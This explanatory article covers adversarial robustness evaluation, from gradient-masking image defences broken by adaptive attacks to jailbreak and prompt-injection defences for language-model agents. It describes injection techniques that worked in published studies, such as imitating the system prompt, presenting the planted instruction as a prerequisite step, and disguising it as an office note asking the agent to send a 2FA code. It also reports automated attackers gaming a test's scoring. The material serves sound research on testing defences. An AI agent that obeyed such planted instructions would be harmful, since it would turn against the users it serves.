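# Why adversarial robustness scores fall as attackers get stronger

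## What does an adversarial robustness score measure?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as its developers intend when someone deliberately picks inputs to make it fail. According to a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Robustness is now also a concern for chatbots and for AI agents, meaning language models that read email, browse the web or run programs on a user's behalf.

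An adversarial robustness score is the percentage of test cases in which a system withstands testers' attacks. Such scores tend to fall over time, sometimes steeply, even for systems that nobody has altered, because of how testers obtain them.

Every adversarial robustness test has a target, an attacker and a judge. The target is the model or system under attack, including any filters and instructions that its operator deploys with it. The attacker, which can be a person, an algorithm, another language model or some mixture of these, produces the attacks. The judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether an attack worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the attacker reached its goal. When the ASR is counted per test case, the robustness score is one minus the ASR.

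### An altered image, a jailbreak and a prompt injection

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which attacked GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs. For each pixel, they worked out whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error, then shifted it that way by the same tiny amount. The shift was about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees no difference. The network had labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images. The attacker here is a short formula, and judging whether the attack worked only requires comparing two labels.

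A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A test might start with a request for help building a phishing website. The attacker then rewrites the request, perhaps as role-play, in a cipher, or in a language that the safety training barely covered. NIST also describes an automated version, where an attacker model writes the prompts and a judge scores the replies. Judging is much harder here than in the panda example, because a person or program must read free text and decide whether it amounts to real help.

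Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, to turn it against its user's intent. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report from NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, describes prompt injection tests that use AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich. The user gives the agent a legitimate task. While doing it, the agent reads an email, file or web page containing a planted instruction, such as one to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction.

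### What the attacker may do

These tests mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that a threat model usually covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

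For image classifiers, the permitted inputs are usually all versions of the original picture in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount, written ε. Language models have no comparable limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, since any text could in principle set off a violation. This makes the problem harder to define for language models, and the possible attacks harder to search.

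What an attacker knows about a model depends mostly on their access to it. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or just the final text. An attacker who can't inspect the target can also develop an attack against another model and then use it on the target, which is called a transferred attack.

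Whatever access the attacker has, security researchers by convention assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The principle goes back to nineteenth-century cryptography, which held that a system's security should depend on keeping its key secret, not its design. The assumption matters because attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack, such as a file of last year's successful jailbreaks, is fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the attacker start after the defence is completely specified and face no limits except the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again.

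Scores against static attacks tend to overstate a defence's robustness because the attacks were tuned on earlier systems and may work badly on a new one even when it has many weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard resistance to static attacks as necessary but of very limited value as evidence.

### Measured and worst-case robustness

The quantity that people usually want is worst-case robustness: the share of test cases for which no permitted input causes failure. Call it R*. What testers can measure is the share of cases for which a particular attacker, A, found no such input. Call that R(A). For every attacker that keeps to the threat model,

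R(A) ≥ R*.

If no permitted input breaks a case, A can't break it either, so both R* and R(A) count it as resisted. If some permitted input does break it, R* counts it as a failure, but R(A) does so only if A found such an input. R(A) therefore includes every truly robust case plus the breakable cases A missed. The two scores are equal only when A finds a breaking input for every case that has one.

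Researchers use R(A) because they usually cannot compute R*. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that checking every permitted change to an image is computationally intractable in general. Running an attack gives an upper bound on R*, and a stronger attack gives a lower, tighter one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to text in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. A lower bound on R* requires a mathematical proof, which is available only for some systems and some kinds of change.

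*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attacker as its average loss under the worst permitted inputs minus its average loss under that attacker. Loss measures how badly the model errs. A very obscure model fails on many inputs that the attacker doesn't find, so nobody can tell it from a robust model by the score alone.

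Even a formatting mismatch can cause the gap. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, behind a filter meant to reject statistically unusual text. On 50 harmful requests, averaged over three runs, their attack succeeded 88.0% of the time. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the researchers made sure that the tokens the attack optimised were the ones the model later received. Without that precaution, success dropped to 9.3%. Subtracting these success rates from 100 gives robustness scores of 12.0 and 90.7 for the same model and filter, so a tester who ran only the weaker version would have greatly overestimated robustness.

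A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that the target fails on that case, while a failed attack leaves open whether another would work. But a single success isn't enough to determine a score. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, so none was perfectly robust, but they found far more successful attacks against some models than others.

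The inequality holds only under two conditions. First, the judge must be right, since false alarms can push a measured score below R*. Second, failure must be defined precisely when the target's answers vary at random. For example, whether a model that complies once in ten thousand tries counts as broken depends on how many attempts the threat model allows.

### Why ordinary test accuracy does not fall in this way

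If an image classifier correctly labels 950 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, a second tester using 1,000 new photographs from the same source might get 943 or 958. The results vary around the true rate, and a larger sample reduces the variation. Extra effort by the second tester won't steadily lower the score, because the photographs are fixed before the classifier runs and don't change in response to it.

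An attacker searches for inputs on which the target model fails, and a more thorough search finds more of them. Uesato and colleagues note that average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, whereas loss under one chosen attacker is a biased estimate of worst-case loss. This bias is always downward, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

Collecting more test cases doesn't make the score less dependent on the attacker. With a score of 80, the standard error from sampling is about 4 percentage points for 100 cases and 0.4 for 10,000. But both tests estimate R(A), robustness to attacker A, and if A is weak, few people need a more precise estimate of it.

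Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so the system would look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who can steer towards the failure may still find it quickly.

Ordinary accuracy can change for other reasons, such as when cameras and subjects change or when test questions leak into training data. But those are changes in the data or the model, and they can raise or lower accuracy.

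### What happens when testers add an attacker

Take 100 test cases and two attackers. Attacker A breaks 20 of them. Attacker B breaks 35. Ten cases fall to both.

| | B breaks the case | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A breaks the case** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| **Total** | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The target scores 80 against A alone and 65 against B alone. If a case counts as broken when either attacker breaks it, 20 + 35 − 10 = 45 cases are broken and the score is 55. Under this rule, adding another attacker can't raise the score, because the 45 broken cases stay broken. The new attacker lowers the score if it breaks any of the remaining 55.

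*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) calls this attack bundling and recommends it over the common practice of reporting only the most successful single attack, which would give 65 in the example. Reporting only the best attack can greatly overstate robustness. If each of 1,000 attacks breaks a different one of 1,000 test cases and no others, every attack has a success rate of 0.1%, which suggests near-perfect robustness, even though the attacks together break every case.

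Averaging over attackers is even worse, because adding weak attackers raises the score. The average score against A and B is 72.5. Adding a third attacker that breaks nothing raises the average to 81.7 but leaves the case-by-case score at 55.

Readers can't do this calculation from published totals alone. If A broke 20 cases and B broke 35, the joint score could be anywhere from 45 (no overlap) to 65 (B broke every case that A did). To narrow that range, readers need a record of which attacker broke which case. The rule also assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on a case and use the best. Goodfellow notes that a service that bans suspicious accounts might prevent this, though an attacker with a private copy of the model can test attacks on that copy and send only the best one.

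### Why two published scores may differ

If a target scores 90 in one report and 40 in a later one, the later report may have used a stronger attacker. The target, the judge or the test cases may also have changed, and any of these can change the score just as much.

A target can change while its name stays the same. Rando and colleagues observe that companies update hosted models without notice, sometimes to block newly published attacks, so two teams that test a model of the same name a few months apart may be testing different systems. Changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or adding a filter also changes the target.

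Judges are a subtler problem, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out its size. Let α be the true rate of successful attacks. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. On average the reported rate is then

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. These figures imply that it caught 90% of real successes and mistook 30% of failures for successes on one system, compared with 76% and 16% on the other. Something similar happens in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges frequently mistook one type of safe response from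 Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

The score also depends on the test cases, because some are easier to break than others and some shouldn't be included. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a well-known jailbreak comparison. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. A model that answers such requests gets a poor score even though answering them isn't wrong.

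Isolating the effect of a stronger attacker requires holding the other three things fixed. CAISI came close to doing this with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which resisted the stock AgentDojo attacks well. Its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for that model on a random portion of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest stock attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time, lowering the robustness score from 89 to 19. Each score covers only one attack, so the score could be even lower if a case counted as a failure whenever any of the attacks succeeded.

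## How did defences for image classifiers lose their published scores?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tested dozens of published defences for image classifiers with stronger attacks, and many of the reported scores fell sharply. The effect of a stronger attacker is unusually clear with image classifiers because little else changes between tests. The threat model is simple, it is easy to judge whether an attack succeeded, and many designers released their trained networks, so a second team could attack the same network.

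Most tests use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual robustness score is robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack. Images the network mislabels without an attack also count as broken. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit on each pixel's change, ε, is 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

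### Following the slope of the loss

The attack that turned a panda into a gibbon moves every pixel once, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and works out the directions afresh after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular, each step is

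x_{t+1} = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))].

Here x_t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives one slope per pixel, and "sign" reduces each slope to +1, −1, or 0 where the loss is flat. If a pixel has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points.

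If the slope is zero or misleading, the search stops or moves in the wrong direction, even if an input that fools the classifier exists within the allowed changes. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A toy classifier shows how it happens. The classifier takes one brightness value between 0 and 1, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and outputs "bright" if the result is above 0.55 and "dark" otherwise. The original input, 0.52, rounds to 0.5 and is correctly classified as "dark". If the attacker may change the input by up to ε = 0.06, they can submit 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and is misclassified as "bright", so the classifier isn't robust on this input.

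PGD starting from 0.52 never finds that out. Take the rounded value as the loss, since a higher value is closer to the wrong answer. The inputs 0.51 and 0.53 also round to 0.5, so the slope at 0.52 is zero and every step leaves the input where it was. Without the rounding, steps of 0.02 would cross the boundary on the second step. (A random start might land above 0.55 by luck, but such luck is much rarer with thousands of pixels.)

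### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early and promising defence, flattened the slope by accident. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a final function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The designers trained a network while dividing its raw scores by a "temperature" of 100. They used its probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way, then ran the second network at temperature 1. They reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that it also stopped the one-step attack.

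In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, from the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the inputs to the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got 96.4% of MNIST images labelled as a wrong digit they chose. The second network had learned raw scores about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division during training. At temperature 1, scores that large put almost all the probability on one class, and the slope becomes so small that it rounds to zero when stored as a 32-bit number.

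*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then introduced three new attacks that fooled distilled networks on every image tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This 100% success rate includes changes of any size, so the size of the change is better evidence of how much distillation helped. Distillation raised the average Euclidean distance needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. It therefore made attacks a little harder, but far less than the earlier drop in attack success from 95% to 0.5% suggested. When Carlini and Wagner raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100, an older attack failed more and more often, as the designers of distillation had found. But the distance to the nearest misclassified input found by the new attack hardly depended on temperature (the correlation was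 −0.05).

### Ten detectors

Since labelling altered images correctly had proved hard, several teams tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They began with a strong existing attack that was not designed to evade detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One of the six, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images.

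They then built attacks for specific detectors. Against the inner-layer detector, they merged the classifier and detector into one function with an eleventh class for "altered", and searched for images that this function would put in a wrong class among the original ten. The attack evaded the detector completely. The average change it needed rose by about a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but was still too small to see. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

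Some of the original results came from quirks of the test images. One detector was designed to identify altered images by their statistical patterns. It worked on MNIST because typical attacks left faint marks in the border of nearly always blank pixels around each digit. The statistical difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

Even an attack designed for a specific detector can be weak. Carlini and Wagner also attacked a detector that randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the images from their first tailored attack. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They found that the attack failed because the values of the function they were optimising ranged too widely for the search to make progress, so they switched to another approach.

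### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* made gradient masking the main explanation for such failures. It examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on masking. Some contained a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Others behaved randomly, and others passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the slope shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

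Attackers can get around a step with no usable slope by substituting a smooth function. Software computes a network's output in a forward pass, then works backwards through the same steps to get the slope. In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, the attacker keeps the original step in the forward pass and uses the substitute only in the backward pass. Rounding barely changes a value, so its substitute can be "output equals input", which has a slope of 1.

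In the toy classifier, the slope at 0.52 now comes out as 1. The first step goes to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second goes to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the classifier outputs "bright". The attack uses the substitute only to choose each step, so the error comes from the real classifier, rounding included. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the substitute to compute the output as well as the slope works far less well, or fails outright.

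Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, resembles the toy example. It replaces each brightness value with a row of on/off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. When the researchers replaced each on/off switch with a ramp on the backward pass, the defence's score fell from 50 to 0.

When a defence is random, the attacker needs a different remedy, which is to average the slope over several runs. Suppose the slope is +3 on half of all runs and −1 on the other half. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should go up. An attacker who measures the slope once per step will go the wrong way half the time and make no progress on average. If the attacker averages ten measurements instead, the result is negative only if two or fewer of them are +3. The probability of that is about 5.5%, so nearly 95% of steps go the right way. This method, called Expectation over Transformation, reduced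 the score of a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network to 0, and ten runs per step were enough there too.

The table compares published and later scores for some of the defences. Adversarial training, in the second row, means training a network on attacked images.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Published score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes brightness as on/off digits | 50 | 0 |
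| The same, with adversarial training | As above | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | Removes or replaces parts, then rebuilds the image | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Redraws it with a generative model | 46 | 9 |

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that averaged over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. One of the seven defences, Defense-GAN, which also redraws the image, lost only part of its score. It still scored 55 on MNIST because the attack worked 45% of the time.

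Masking produces signs that a careful reader could have spotted in the original papers. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and more, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80 against its designers' white-box attack but 67 against images transferred from another network. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, random guessing that finds inputs that fool the classifier where PGD finds none, and an attack that still fails on some images even when it can change them without limit.

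### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their defences in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

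The table shows CIFAR-10 scores for the defences whose published and later figures are most comparable. ε is about 0.031, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Published score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes/no questions | 57 | under 5 |
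| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree in their errors | 48.4 | 0 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50 | 32 |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others before classifying it | about 57 | 43.9 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Uses one attack-trained detector per class | 55 | 37 |

The researchers needed no new techniques to lower these scores. Many designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack built for an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own, or had run a suitable attack badly. Ensemble diversity is the clearest example, because the defence stayed the same while the attack improved. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered the score from 48 to 26. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20, and 250 steps lowered it to 10.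 Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7. For the remaining images, the researchers switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. This lowered the score to 5, and a few repeats lowered it to 0.

The defence based on error-correcting codes scored nearly 40% at an ε of 0.5, which suggested that the evaluation was flawed. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. The defence's software applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled out but instead made the slope numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps, using a better loss and making repeated attempts broke the defence.

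The k-Winners designers deliberately masked the gradient by making their network's output change so erratically that the gradient at one point was no guide to the output nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to almost zero.

The researchers who re-tested asymmetrical adversarial training thought its designers had done everything right, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. They then found a flaw in the designers' own adaptive attack. It tried to raise the outputs of all the wrong classes' detectors, which wasted part of the permitted change to the image, because an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the classifier picks. Correcting this and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered one version's robustness score from 30 to 11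 and the other's from 55 to 37. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered the score by only one more point, so the researchers thought a much lower score was unlikely, though they acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

In several of these cases, the robustness that remained came from ordinary adversarial training. Mixup inference fell to 43.9, and the adversarially trained network underneath it scored 42.5 without the extra blending, so the blending had mostly hindered weak attackers.

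### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that happens to stop it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which was meant only as a minimum test that anyone could run without making choices. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

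Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. Auto-PGD begins with large steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

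The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses the standard loss, which very large raw scores can flatten, as happened with distillation. The other uses a ratio. In its simplest form,

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_1st − z_3rd),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 6 and the next two score 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiply every score by 100 and it is −200/500, still −0.4, so a network can't flatten this loss by inflating its scores. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 81.30% of images correctly without an attack. Auto-PGD with the standard loss left 79.67%, which looks like near-immunity, and with the ratio it left 41.16%.

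The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs only the network's numerical outputs, not their slope. Croce and Hein kept the settings of all four attacks fixed across every network and collection of pictures. They relied on variety instead of tuning, because on some networks one attack fails badly but another works. One k-Winners network scored 79.28 with no attack, and its designers had reported 52.4 under attack. FAB did not lower the score, but Square Attack brought it down to 20.44, and the full set brought it to 18.50.

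Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower score than the published one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. One MNIST network fell from 64.25 to 0. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published score, which the network's designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine networks with random components, adding averaging over the randomness to the attack. All nine scores fell, seven by more than 10 points.

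These results make AutoAttack a good check on careless testing, but its scores are only upper bounds on a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the four defences both teams had tested, while their own attacks broke those two completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defences that detect and reject images.

### Why adversarial training held up

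Adversarial training has a much better record. Mądry and colleagues chose a network's weights, θ, to solve

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the designer adjusts the weights to make that worst loss small. In practice, the designer runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

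In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy under attack of 46% on CIFAR-10 and more than 89% on MNIST, and invited others to attack both networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* measured 47% on CIFAR-10, so it didn't lower the reported score. In 2020 Croce and Hein lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 47.04%, which they listed as the published figure, to 44.04%, and the MNIST score from 89.62% to 88.50%. Later variants lost similar amounts. A CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data fell from 62.5% to 59.53%, and one pretrained on other images fell from 57.4% to 54.92%.

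Part of the explanation is that the original test had used a strong attack, so later attackers had less room to lower the score. To check how much PGD might be missing, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find much worse inputs, though they accepted that isolated ones might exist. Later results fit the conjecture well.

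The attack used in training matters just as much, because a network trained against a weak attack learns to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80 to 30, a lower score than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding. ME-Net fell to 32, probably for the same reason, while the same type of network with plain adversarial training scores over 40.

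For one MNIST network, Croce and Hein could calculate the most by which their attack, AutoAttack, might fall short of the worst case. The network's designers had reported a score of 96.38% and proved that at least 93.32% of the test images resist every permitted change. AutoAttack lowered the score to 93.96%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. No such proof exists for the CIFAR-10 networks above, so how much further their scores could fall is unknown.

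The 2017 CIFAR-10 network's score is stable but low. It labels 44.04% of test images correctly under attack and 87.14% without one, compared with about 95% without an attack for a good ordinary network. The highest CIFAR-10 score under AutoAttack in 2020, at the usual ε of 8/255, was 59.53%. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended networks, and according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists the best known accuracy of each beside its AutoAttack score.

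In 2025 Rando and colleagues still described robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved after a decade of research. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training continues to withstand attacks but scales poorly to larger models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of change, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Randomised smoothing is the main alternative with a proof, but the proof typically covers only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

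## What happened when language-model defences met adaptive attackers?

By the time language models needed defences, researchers working on image classifiers had learned to test every defence with attacks designed for it. Most designers of language-model defences didn't do this. Some replayed fixed lists of jailbreaks that had worked on older models. Others ran a general-purpose attack algorithm, often on a small budget, without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, judged this testing worse than that of image-classifier defences a decade earlier.

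In October 2025 they published new attacks on twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (Here, a higher figure is worse for the defence.)

### One loop, four attackers

Attacks on image classifiers follow the slope of the loss. Text is harder to search this way, because a word can't change by a tiny amount and swapping one word can alter a model's reply completely. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe attacks as a more general loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them against the defended target, selects the most promising, and uses the results to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues built four versions of this loop.

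The gradient version uses GCG, an existing algorithm that adds a short string to a harmful request. At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in the string. It then tries a batch of replacements and keeps the one that makes a compliant reply most likely. Standard GCG tunes a 20-token string over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and used this version against only one defence.

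In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacker model with no safety training writes a candidate attack, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. It runs 32 sessions for each test case, and a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to favour attacks that scored well.

The search version doesn't change the attacker model's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a sample of earlier attempts, along with the target's responses, and writes new ones. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10 to show how close it came to succeeding. Without these grades, the search would be little better than guessing. The program also keeps the best attempts of several kinds, so the search explores more than one idea. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per case.

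The fourth version was a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each built on an AgentDojo task. Participants wrote the text the agent would read, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised their attempts. Shorter successful attacks earned more points.

Automated attackers sometimes learned to exploit the way a test was scored. One defence's test measured whether an attacker could make the model output a chosen phrase. The reinforcement-learning attacker repeated the phrase many times, which makes a model likely to echo it. The resulting high score was weak evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded by exploiting the scoring.

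### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest defences change only the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the prompt and tells the model to focus on them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are based on the assumption that a prompt injection works by distracting the model from the user's task.

AgentDojo's static attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Contest participants produced another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A common technique was to present the planted instruction as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, which can work even when the agent is still following the user's task.

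The 1% figure also makes Spotlighting look better than it was. In the detailed results, it comes from a model already trained to resist injections, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it.

RPO, the third defence of this type, is meant to stop jailbreaks. Its designers used an algorithm to find a protective prompt that blocks a collection of known attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these three defences and the kinds that worked without them.

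### Training on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will resist others. StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks by training the model to disrupt its internal processing when that processing would lead to harmful output.

AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. AI agents have since developed further attacks on MetaSecAlign. The reinforcement-learning attack had a 100% success rate against StruQ in the cases tested and against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. Most of its attempts imitated the system prompt, so that the instruction appeared to come from the operator.

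Image classifiers trained on weak attacks had failed in the same way. A model can learn to recognise the examples in its training set without learning what makes an instruction illegitimate, and an attacker can write something unlike any of those examples.

### Filters

A filter is a separate model that reads the target's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. Filters are popular because they leave the target unchanged. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is proprietary.

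The search attack received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters. Against the fourth, PIGuard, it succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for the static attack.

The successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as one saying that company policy requires someone to log a change or notify a coordinator. Real emails and calendar entries contain plenty of such notes, so a filter that checks the text but not the user's request can't block these injections without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail. The filters were already too strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector.

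### Hidden checks

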